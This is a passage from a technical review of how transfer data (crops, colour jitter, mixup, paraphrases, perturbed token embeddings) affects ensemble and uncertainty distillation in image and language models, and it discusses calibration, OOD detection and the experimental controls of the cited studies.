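One test was gender classification, with training photographs only of young blonde women and older men who were not blond. A student distilled on these photographs disagreed with its teacher on 2,351 test images, and 96% of those came from groups missing from the training set. Their disagreements were therefore a good guide to what the transfer set lacked.

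Adding the generated images raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 53.4% to 88.2%, close to the teacher's 91.9%. Most of this gain came from editing photographs towards the other class, which gave 87.0% without the gap-based adjustment. The adjustment mattered more for recognising sports in unfamiliar places, where editing alone raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.1% and both steps together raised it to 58.7%.

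These images would probably teach a student little about disagreement, because the method searches for images on which the teacher is confident. If the teacher were an ensemble, its members would mostly agree on them. Popp and colleagues report accuracy in their main tests, not calibration or OOD detection.

For language models, several methods from 2026 choose which tokens (pieces of text) to distil on, without changing the text. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) selects the positions where the student's entropy is highest. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) gives more weight to tokens where the student's prediction is uncertain and the teacher's is confident. *SRA* (2026) consults the teacher when the two models' most probable tokens differ.

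A large gap between teacher and student can be a reason to distil less. In *DemoPSD* (2026), the teacher has information that the student lacks, such as the correct answer. Strong disagreement at a token is a sign that this information has distorted the teacher's predictions, so the method weakens distillation there.

*Tiny Evidence Region Localization with Selective Contrastive On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) is the most similar work to the 2022 method. It selects tokens where two teachers disagree, then checks which teacher the student is closer to. But it uses one teacher as a bad example and trains the student away from it, whereas an ensemble student has to keep both teachers' predictions.

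Choosing inputs by any such gap also has to improve on simpler perturbations. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) improved small language models with random perturbations that did not depend on the teacher's or the student's predictions. The perturbations had to be large enough to change the teacher's predictions but small enough to keep those predictions informative. They found the right size only by trial and error, and they leave open how to choose better inputs.

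## Image transformations and mixup as transfer data

Nam and colleagues' perturbations require a gradient through at least one ensemble member for every batch. Cropping, recolouring or blending images takes almost no computation by comparison. But these changes are not chosen to produce disagreement, so engineers have to hope that the ensemble's members will make different predictions on the altered images.

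### Crops and flips with fresh targets

Researchers routinely shift and mirror training images to add variety. In distillation, they must also choose a target for each altered copy. Malinin and colleagues reused the ensemble's prediction for the original image. Englesson and Azizpour (2019), in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, queried the ensemble again on each copy.

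In one study, CIFAR images were padded, randomly cropped and mirrored, because the results still look like natural photographs. The ensemble had 15 ResNets of 32 or 110 layers, and the student was one network of the same depth, trained by mean distillation. Suppose a crop cuts off part of a dog, and the ensemble's confidence in "dog" drops from 0.999 to 0.9. Reusing the original image's target would teach the student to stay at 0.999, but the ensemble's prediction on the crop teaches it how much confidence to lose when part of the evidence is missing.

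With the new targets, the student was noticeably less confident about SVHN house numbers. The evidence is two entropy histograms with no AUROC, and they don't show whether entropy also rose on familiar images. The comparison student had learned from sharpened targets, which mix the ensemble's prediction with the true label. Sharpening makes a student more confident, so it may account for some of the difference.

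Englesson and Azizpour measured calibration by NLL but did not use it to compare the old and new targets. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's NLL was 0.743 and the student's was 0.819. A student 1.5 times as deep reached 0.786. They also report that stronger transformations, which usually harm ordinary training, helped their students, but they give no figures.

The ensemble had apparently trained with the same kinds of crops and flips, so its members probably agreed on most of the copies. An alteration new to the ensemble might reveal more disagreement.

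### Colour changes the teacher never saw

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* that a student trained on the same data as its teacher may underestimate the teacher's uncertainty, because the teacher has overfitted those images. Separate data for the student would solve this but leave fewer images for training. They therefore kept the same images and added colour jitter, which had not been used to train the teacher. The jitter randomly changed brightness, contrast, hue and saturation by up to 0.2 in either direction.

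The teacher was a single network with Monte Carlo dropout, not an ensemble. It labelled every pixel of street scenes (the CamVid dataset) in one task and estimated depth in indoor photographs (NYU Depth V2) in another. For street scenes, the student predicted a normal distribution over each class's logit. Malinin and colleagues had suggested this logistic-normal format but not tried it, and training was much more stable with it than with a Dirichlet. The student also learned from the true labels.

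Besides ECE, the table gives the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). To compute it, researchers discard the most uncertain pixels first and compare the remaining error with the error left after discarding the pixels with the largest errors first. A lower AUSE is better. For depth, ECE compares the predicted distribution of depths with the observed one.

| Model | ECE, CamVid | AUSE, CamVid | ECE, NYU | AUSE, NYU |
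|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout teacher, no jitter | 0.0037 | 0.0162 | 0.0579 | 0.0588 |
| Dropout teacher, jitter | 0.0039 | 0.0162 | 0.0571 | 0.0590 |
| Student, no jitter | 0.0046 | 0.0219 | 0.0540 | 0.0591 |
| Student, jitter | 0.0029 | 0.0160 | 0.0513 | 0.0580 |
| Student of a five-network ensemble | 0.0030 | 0.0191 | 0.0563 | 0.0593 |

On CamVid, jitter cut the student's AUSE by 27%, which brought it level with the teacher's. The ECE also fell, but every model's ECE was already below half a percentage point. On NYU, jitter improved ECE by only 5% and AUSE by only 2%. The table gives no spread between runs, so the NYU differences could be due to chance.

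Training the teacher with the same jitter did not improve it. Shen and colleagues conclude that the student gains because it trains on teacher predictions closer to those the teacher makes at test time, not because of augmentation itself. But the student may have needed the regularisation more than the teacher did. On CamVid, it started from the teacher's finished weights and trained for another 80,000 steps on the same scenes, so it had more opportunity to overfit. A better control would be to train the student on jittered images with the teacher's predictions for the original ones, much as Englesson and Azizpour did with crops.

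The argument about overfitting also applies to ensembles, probably more strongly than to dropout teachers. Independently trained networks may hardly differ on training images, while dropout can make a teacher's predictions vary even there. The experiment is less informative about ensembles, because Shen and colleagues distilled a five-network ensemble with jitter but trained no student without it for comparison. The ensemble's student ranked errors less well than the dropout student, which they attribute to having only five predictions per image.

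### How mixup makes members disagree

Penso and colleagues used mixup, which blends two training images pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(0.2,\,0.2)$$

Ordinary mixup training blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportions. Here the ensemble's predictions on the blended image replace the blended label.

Mixup can move an image to where the classes meet without calculating a gradient. On a line from a photograph of a truck ($\lambda=0$) to one of a cat ($\lambda=1$), training fixes the members' predictions at both ends, but not the point where each member switches from "truck" to "cat". If two members have log-odds for "cat" of $20(\lambda-0.45)$ and $20(\lambda-0.55)$, both are almost certain at either end. At the midpoint, they give "cat" probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and their mutual information is 0.111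 nats.

At $\lambda=0.9$, the mutual information in this example is only 0.0002. The Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution favours values near 0 and 1, so about two-thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image. This may be why blending closed only part of the gap in agreement between training and test images. On CIFAR-100, two members chose the same label for 97.5% of training images and 88.6% of blends, which closed 35% of the gap. Blending closed 65% of it on CIFAR-10 and 29% on STL-10.

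The student is the network described earlier that takes random noise as an extra input. For each batch of images, write $\hat p_m$ for the list of all predictions by member $m$ and $\hat q_m$ for the list produced by one draw of noise. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[k(\hat p_i,\hat p_j)+k(\hat q_i,\hat q_j)-2k(\hat p_i,\hat q_j)\Big]$$

where $k$ is large when two lists are similar. The last term rewards draws that resemble members, and the middle term penalises draws that resemble each other. No draw has to copy a particular member. Because each list covers a whole batch, a draw has to behave like one function across many images, so the student can also learn how predictions on different images vary together.

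### Mixup's share of the gain

Penso and colleagues trained this student and a Dirichlet student with and without mixup. Agreement is the share of test images on which two simulated members choose the same label.

| Dataset | Student | Accuracy, without | Accuracy, mixup | Agreement, without | Agreement, mixup | ECE, without | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | Noise input | 65.1% | 80.9% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 0.050 | 0.026 |
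| STL-10 | Dirichlet | 72.2% | 78.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.120 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise input | 92.6% | 93.7% | 99.2% | 93.7% | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dirichlet | 90.4% | 90.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise input | 68.3% | 74.6% | 97.6% | 88.2% | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dirichlet | 71.2% | 68.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.145 | 0.159 |

The noise-input student was more accurate than the Dirichlet student on STL-10 and CIFAR-100 only with mixup, and it was less accurate without it. However, mixup made the Dirichlet student worse on CIFAR-100.

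The gains have different sources on different datasets. On CIFAR-100, the noise-input student's agreement moved 37% of the way towards the ensemble's 72.0%, so it did learn some of the disagreement. On STL-10, its accuracy rose by 16 points while its agreement did not change. That dataset had only 4,000 images left for training, and mixup turned them into 100,000 blends, so the student probably benefited from the larger number of inputs. On CIFAR-10, the student's ECE fell to 0.008, well below the ensemble's own 0.056, so its better calibration can't mean that it copied the ensemble more faithfully.

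A test by Penso and colleagues suggests that the Dirichlet's limited format explains only a small part of the student's failure, though they suspect it is the cause. When they fitted a Dirichlet directly to the ensemble's predictions on each CIFAR-100 test image, simulated members agreed on 77.1% of the images, only five points more than the real members. Members simulated from the trained student agreed on 100%.

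Real images could do better or worse than blends. On STL-10, the dataset's unlabelled photographs raised a Dirichlet student's accuracy to 80.8%, with an ECE of 0.012, which beats mixup with the same format. On CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images raised the student's ECE from 0.145 to 0.214, a much larger deterioration than Malinin and colleagues had found. Images generated by a generative adversarial network transferred poorly.

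For OOD detection, the researchers plotted how well mutual information separated SVHN from familiar images. The noise-input student with mixup generally did better than the other students. The researchers did not plot the same student without mixup, so mixup's share of this gain is unknown.

### New teacher outputs or ordinary regularisation

Augmentation also improves networks trained without distillation, because it makes the training set harder to memorise. An improvement in the student therefore does not prove that the altered images revealed anything new about the ensemble. Studies of this question control for different factors.

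| Study | Held constant | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Englesson and Azizpour | Cropped and mirrored images | Targets for the original or the altered image |
| Shen and colleagues | Colour jitter | Whether the student or the teacher trains on it |
| Penso and colleagues | Training images | Targets from all members, or only from those that had not seen the image |
| *Beyond Dark Knowledge* | Mixup | Labels or a teacher's predictions as targets |

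The comparison by Penso and colleagues is the most informative because it changes the ensemble's outputs without changing the images. It uses the ensemble described earlier whose members each trained on 90% of the data. The next table adds the result of blending.

| Transfer set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE | Accuracy, STL-10 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, all members | 91.0% | 0.048 | 66.4% | 0.107 | 64.5% | 0.088 |
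| Same images, members that had not seen them | 91.0% | 0.009 | 67.7% | 0.016 | 62.9% | 0.053 |
| Blends, all members | 93.8% | 0.010 | 75.0% | 0.016 | 77.3% | 0.097 |

On both CIFAR datasets, new teacher outputs for the same images greatly improved calibration but hardly affected accuracy. The images were unchanged, so regularisation from altered images can't explain this. Blending images improved calibration as much and also raised accuracy, by almost nine points on CIFAR-100. New teacher outputs seem enough to explain the better calibration, while the higher accuracy needs new images. The STL-10 results only partly fit, since blending raised accuracy but slightly worsened ECE.

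The new targets may have helped only by lowering the student's confidence everywhere, since ensemble members are less confident about images they have not seen. If so, temperature scaling might work equally well, but Penso and colleagues did not report results after scaling.

*Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (2023) takes the opposite view of augmentation. It relies on the distillation loss for accuracy and a separate augmentation loss for calibration, and recommends giving the augmentation loss more weight than usual. Blended labels may well help, but they aren't necessary, since Penso and colleagues lowered ECE without them.

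*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) compares mixup and distillation separately and together, though with one teacher instead of an ensemble. On CIFAR-100, a small network reached 79.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 81.1% with mixup, 82.8% with distillation and 86.3% with both. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. Because the distillation loss used no labels, regularisation by blended labels can't fully explain this result.

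Its calibration results are less reliable. Adding mixup to distillation halved ECE from 0.040 to 0.020, but with the weakest of four teachers it raised ECE slightly, from 0.031 to 0.036. For mixup without a teacher, the reported ECE is 0.048, but the network's average confidence was 91.2% and its accuracy 81.1%. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between those two numbers, so the true value must be at least 0.10, which would mean that mixup alone left the network badly overconfident.

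The same experiments suggest that students may lose some of an ensemble's disagreement on blends. There, the students' predictions changed more gradually from one class to the other than their teachers' did. The average KL divergence between the best teacher and its student was 0.039 on real images and 0.320 on blends. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* presents the more gradual change as something useful that the student learned independently. But the student was trained only to copy the teacher, so it may just have copied it poorly. In the truck-and-cat example, the disagreement comes from two sharp switches at different points, and a student that smooths both switches would lose much of it.

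### Stronger augmentation and newer students

The best recent evidence comes from Park, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching*. They used a variance-based counterpart of mutual information to measure how much ensemble members' predictions vary on several transfer sets for CIFAR-10. These included images altered with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and colour changes, and CINIC-10, which contains other photographs of the same ten classes.

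| Images | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|
| Training images | 0.0018 |
| Training images with mixup | 0.0355 |
| Training images with mixup and RandAugment | 0.0948 |
| Validation images | 0.0436 |
| CINIC-10, without its CIFAR-10 images | 0.1436 |

Mixup multiplied the variance by 20, which brought it close to the level on unseen images. Adding RandAugment doubled that level.

Park, Nam and colleagues then trained three kinds of student on plain images, mixup, mixup with RandAugment, and CINIC-10. All three learned more diverse predictions as the ensemble's variance rose, but more variance did not always improve their performance. The Dirichlet student performed best with mixup alone, and the noise-input student performed best with mixup and RandAugment. Only the flow-matching student, which the researchers had proposed, kept improving up to CINIC-10.

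The flow-matching student takes features from a frozen network and learns to turn random noise into plausible logits. Each training step draws noise $z_0$ and one ensemble member's logits $z_1$, mixes them, and trains a small network to predict the direction $z_1-z_0$. At test time, the student starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions for a few steps, so each start simulates another member.

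On SVHN, the flow-matching student had an AUROC of 0.934 and the noise-input student 0.932, close to the ensemble's 0.935. The mean student scored 0.912 and the Dirichlet student 0.895. On three other sets of photographs with CIFAR-10's labels, the flow-matching student's ECE ranged from 0.034 to 0.076, compared with 0.048 to 0.093 for the mean student and 0.020 to 0.066 for the ensemble. These tests compare students rather than transfer sets, so they don't measure how much the augmentation contributed to detection or to calibration under shift.

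Park and colleagues, who developed the latent factor model, trained a flow-matching student on CIFAR-100 and got much worse results than the inventors of flow-matching distillation had reported. They measured 64.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.114, compared with the inventors' 76.1% and 0.056. The worse results may reflect a transfer set of ordinary training images, on which the ensemble varies least, but the two experiments also used different networks and ensembles.

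### What blends and colour changes cannot reach

Every mixup blend lies on a straight line between two training images. In the three-spiral example, blends would fill the spaces between the arms but would not extend beyond the outermost points, where Malinin and colleagues placed their ring. Colour jitter doesn't change outlines, and cropping and mirroring a picture of a dog still produces a picture of a dog. None of these methods can make a house number from pictures of animals and vehicles.

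No combination of augmentations that Park, Nam and colleagues tried raised the variance of the ensemble's predictions on training images above 0.101. The variance on CINIC-10 was much higher, at 0.144, even though CINIC-10 contains no new classes. The AUROC of 0.932 suggests that a student can still generalise from blended images to house numbers, but its transfer set contained no examples of how the ensemble's members disagree on house numbers.

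Shen and colleagues tested unseen classes by leaving pedestrians and cyclists out of CamVid training and comparing the resulting uncertainty with that of models trained on every class. Uncertainty on these classes rose for both teacher and student, and more for the student. They did not repeat the test without jitter. If the people remained visible in the training scenes and only their labels were missing, the student had also seen the teacher's predictions on them during distillation, which would make the test easier. The student also did better than its teacher on street scenes from other cities, but that comparison did not isolate the effect of jitter either.

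Held-out photographs don't look artificial the way blends do, and Park and colleagues recommend them as transfer data, but there are usually too few. Penso and colleagues distilled on 10,000 CIFAR-100 validation images. The student's agreement (87.2%) and expected calibration error (0.014) were slightly better than with 300,000 blends, but its accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 74.6% with the blends.

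Even among familiar classes, mixup helps with some image corruptions and not others. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, distilling from a large ResNet with mixup raised accuracy on the foggiest CIFAR-100 images from 46.9% to 56.0%, and on the lowest-contrast ones from 26.9% to 38.2%. Both corruptions resemble a blend with a plain grey image. Accuracy fell from 19.5% to 18.2% on heavily pixelated images, which don't resemble such a blend.

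## Paraphrased and perturbed text for language models

Text can't be changed in small steps the way an image can, by shifting a pixel one grey level. A language model turns each token from a fixed vocabulary into a vector, its embedding. A gradient step like the one in ODS could move the embedding of "good" slightly towards that of "bad", but no word has the resulting embedding. Researchers therefore either rewrite the text itself or feed the network vectors that don't correspond to any text.

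### Rewriting sentences

In *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2019) made up to 20 altered copies of each training sentence. They blanked out random words, swapped words for others of the same part of speech, or kept only a short run of words. The copies were often not fluent, but the teacher could still provide targets for them. Blanking out "loved" in "I loved the comedy" should make the teacher less confident, which shows the student how much that word matters. On film-review sentiment, a small student reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 86.7% when trained on the labels alone. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the altered sentences from that of distillation.

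Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh (2021), in *MATE-KD*, note a further problem with embedding steps, which is that teacher and student usually have different embedding tables, so a step in one has no meaning in the other. They instead masked about 30% of the tokens and trained another language model to replace them with words that maximise the KL divergence between teacher and student. This resembles the gap-based perturbation of Nam and colleagues, but it uses one teacher and so does not measure disagreement within an ensemble.

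One rewrite turned a "surprisingly faithful remake" into a "surprisingly terrible remake". The original label no longer fits, but this doesn't matter because the teacher labels the new sentence.

Much of the benefit came from simply adding new sentences. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, plain distillation reached 84.1% accuracy. Filling the gaps with a language model that was not trained to increase the divergence raised this to 85.3%, and the full method reached 85.8%. Rashid and colleagues kept most of each sentence partly to avoid out-of-distribution text, which the teacher was not trained on. But such text may be the most useful for a student that must keep an ensemble's disagreement.

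*Ask to Distill* (2026) uses token-level discrepancies between teacher and student to train a question writer that produces whole new questions. The method then removes near-duplicates and distils on the remaining questions. This is also a way to find what one student has not learned from one teacher.

### Dist²ill: one pass instead of many samples

Vejendla, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation via Distillation of Bayesian Large Language Models*, distilled a teacher that represents uncertainty about its own weights. A later version calls the method Dist²ill. The teacher starts from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, and adds a small trainable update to its weight matrices:

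$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad A_{ij} \sim \mathcal N(M_{ij},\,\Omega_{ij}^2)$$

The original weights $W_0$ stay fixed, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. Training fits a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of $A$. Each random draw of $A$ gives a slightly different network, which serves as an ensemble member. The researchers drew 100 networks for each training question and averaged their predicted probabilities for each possible answer.

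The student has the same base model and one fixed update, so it answers in a single pass. At training step $t$, its loss is

$$L_t = \alpha_t\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q) - (1-\alpha_t)\ln q_y, \qquad \alpha_t = \min(t/1000,\,1)$$

The true label $y$ guides the student at first, but after 1,000 of the 10,000 steps only the teacher's average prediction does. This is mean distillation, so the student's output can't show whether the 100 networks disagreed.

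The later version also covers questions with written-out reasoning. For these, a model answers each question several times, and the researchers count how often each answer appears. The student learns to write several candidate answers in one response and give each a probability. This preserves a spread of answers, but the spread comes from randomly sampling one model's text, not from differences between networks.

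### What the paraphrases contributed

Vejendla and colleagues first tested the effect of transfer set size by distilling on random subsets of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. As the transfer set shrank to a tenth of the full data, both ECE and NLL got worse. They therefore had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, paraphrase each question in their four smallest datasets, which roughly doubled the transfer sets. The paraphrases had only the teacher's predictions as labels.

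WinoGrande, in the table, tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to, and ARC consists of school science questions.

| Dataset | ECE, teacher | ECE, student, originals only | ECE, student, with paraphrases | NLL, teacher | NLL, student, originals only | NLL, student, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 0.099 | 0.130 | 0.092 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
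| WinoGrande, medium | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

With paraphrases, ECE fell by 29% to 55% on three datasets. On ARC-Easy, the change in ECE was smaller than the variation between runs, but NLL improved, partly because accuracy rose from 89.5% to 91.4%. The number of draws is enough to explain why the student scored better than the teacher, since more draws improve calibration and the student's targets averaged 100 draws, while the teacher used only 10 at test time.

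The experiment did not separate the effect of paraphrasing from that of a larger transfer set, because every paraphrase added a question. Adding paraphrases may also have changed how often the student trained on each original question. If both versions trained for 10,000 steps of 16 questions, each student saw 160,000 questions, and doubling the set halved the repetitions of each original. Less repetition could reduce overconfidence even if the paraphrases provided no new information about the teacher.

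One useful control would give each paraphrase the teacher's prediction for the original question, as some image studies reused the original target for a cropped copy. Another would add the same number of new questions. It would also help to know how much the 100 networks disagreed on the paraphrases, since they may answer a paraphrase the same way as the original question.

### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

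To measure the effect of dataset shift, the researchers trained models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested them on ARC and on college chemistry and physics questions. The ordinary network in the table is the same base model, fine-tuned on the labels.

| Test questions | ECE, teacher | ECE, student | NLL, ordinary network | NLL, teacher | NLL, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
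| ARC-Challenge | 0.056 | 0.055 | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| College chemistry | 0.167 | 0.137 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| College physics | 0.128 | 0.157 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 1.34 |

The student's NLL is close to the teacher's everywhere and far below the ordinary network's. But on the college questions, giving each of the four options a probability of 0.25 would score $\ln 4 = 1.39$, which is only slightly worse than the student and better than the ordinary network, which is confident in wrong answers. The student was also less accurate than the ordinary network on all four sets (39.6% against 45.8% in chemistry), so its advantage in NLL comes mostly from lower confidence. Temperature scaling might provide much of that advantage, but the baselines don't include it.

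The researchers paraphrased four datasets but not OpenBookQA, so these results do not show whether paraphrases help under distribution shift. The researchers also did not test OOD detection.

### A text student whose disagreement was measured

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* does measure disagreement, but its transfer set is unaltered. The teacher is one language model queried with 10 to 20 differently worded instructions, each acting as an ensemble member. A Dirichlet student learned from the teacher's predictions on Amazon reviews. The table gives the average mutual information on two other kinds of text, and the AUROC for distinguishing that text from Amazon reviews.

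| OOD text | Disagreement, teacher | Disagreement, student | AUROC, teacher | AUROC, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| YouTube comments | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

On YouTube comments, the student showed less than half the teacher's disagreement but detected the comments equally well. On film reviews, the teacher's disagreement was no better than guessing at detection, so the student can't have got its AUROC of 0.82 by copying it. Repeating this experiment with paraphrased reviews would test altered text more directly than the experiment in Dist²ill does.

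### Perturbing text during pretraining

Cai and colleagues took the other route in November 2026 and gave networks inputs that are not text at all. They worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token. To give teacher and student the same perturbation despite their different embedding tables, they defined it over the vocabulary. Write $o_v$ for a vector with a 1 in the place of token $v$ and zeros elsewhere. Additive noise and adjacent-token blending replace the vector at position $t$ with

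$$\tilde o_t = o_{x_t} + \sigma u_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde o_t = \lambda\,o_{x_{2t}} + (1-\lambda)\,o_{x_{2t+1}}$$

Each network then multiplies $\tilde o_t$ by its own embedding table.

The noise $u_t$ puts small random weights on eight tokens drawn from the vocabulary. With $\sigma = 0.4$, the true token keeps its weight of 1 and each random token gets a positive or negative weight, typically about 0.14 in size. Adjacent blending merges each pair of neighbouring tokens into one position. With $\lambda = 0.8$, "the cat sat down" becomes two positions, where the first is 80% "the" and 20% "cat" and the second is 80% "sat" and 20% "down". A third method, parallel blending, mixes two unrelated documents position by position.

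The student first learned to match the teacher's next-token predictions on perturbed inputs, then continued with ordinary distillation on clean text. The researchers tried a 135-million-weight student with a 1.7-billion-weight teacher, and a 0.5-billion-weight student with a 1.5-billion-weight teacher. The table gives the reduction in loss on clean held-out text compared with using ordinary distillation throughout.

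| Perturbation | Gain, 135 million (nats) | Best perturbed stage | Gain, 0.5 billion (nats) | Best perturbed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent blending | 0.025 | 30% | 0.020 | 30% |
| Additive noise | 0.019 | 50% | 0.012 | 30–50% |
| Parallel blending | 0.018 | 30% | 0.012 | 15% |

A gain of 0.025 nats raises the probability given to the correct next token by about 2.5% on (geometric) average. That is small, but at this model size distillation improved on ordinary next-token training by only 0.017 nats. At 0.5 billion weights, three random starts gave gains of 0.019 to 0.021 nats, and average accuracy on seven other tasks rose from 52.5% to 53.5%.

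Longer perturbed stages could do harm. When blending took up 70% of training, the smaller student ended up worse than one trained without a teacher. For the larger student, the best noise strength was 0.75. At 0.4, the teacher's loss rose by only 0.07 nats and the student learned little, while at 1.2 the teacher's loss rose by 3.5 nats and the student got worse.

These results support querying a teacher on inputs outside the data, but they don't show whether a student would keep an ensemble's disagreement. The study used a single teacher and measured prediction loss on ordinary text, and it did not test calibration or OOD detection.

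### Where the gain came from

The controls suggest that the gain from additive noise comes from the teacher's outputs on perturbed text. All of them used the smaller student with noise in the first half of training, a setup that gained 0.015 nats on average over three random starts.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Noise in the teacher's input only | About 90% of the gain |
| Noise in the student's input only | About a third of the gain |
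| Noise without a teacher | 0.003 nats better than ordinary next-token training |
| Clean inputs, softened targets | At most 0.003 nats |
| Clean inputs, weaker teacher at first | Within 0.003 nats of ordinary distillation |

Noise makes the teacher less certain, so the gain could have come from softer targets alone. Cai and colleagues tested this by flattening the teacher's predictions on clean text to the same entropy, which produced almost no gain. Blending puts two tokens in every position, so its gain could have come from showing the student twice as much text. When they gave the student only the text that ordinary distillation used, adjacent blending still gained 0.028 nats.

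The benefit also persisted when the text was repeated, which is relevant to small transfer sets like those in Dist²ill. With 16 passes over the same text, noise gained 0.020 and 0.023 nats in two runs, compared with 0.008 without a teacher. The gain was 0.032 before the researchers tuned weight decay, a standard regulariser, so part of that larger gain was regularisation that weight decay could provide more simply.

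Replacing whole tokens gave the opposite pattern. When the researchers swapped 15% of the tokens for random ones, the student gained 0.013 nats if only its own input changed, but 0.003 if the teacher's did too. They explain that replacement, unlike noise, removes the true token, so the teacher predicts the continuation of a different text. The finding about the teacher's input therefore needs to be tested on Tang and colleagues' word swaps before it can be applied to them.

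When noise was added only to the teacher's input, the student kept most of the gain without ever seeing a perturbed input. So the gain did not come mainly from learning what to predict in a region the transfer set had left out. Cai and colleagues also moved the inputs slightly in the direction of the noise and compared how the teacher's and student's predictions changed. The correlation between the changes was at most about 0.03, even for students trained on perturbed inputs, although the long clean stage of training may have erased something learned earlier.

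They suggest that noisy targets stop the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions. Consistent with this, averaging the teacher's predictions over four draws of noise reduced the gain from 0.012 to 0.008 nats. This effect could be a drawback when the teacher is an ensemble, because differences between members may be among the details the student loses. Perturbing only the ensemble's input would be riskier still, because the student would learn to reproduce on clean text the ensemble's disagreement on perturbed text.
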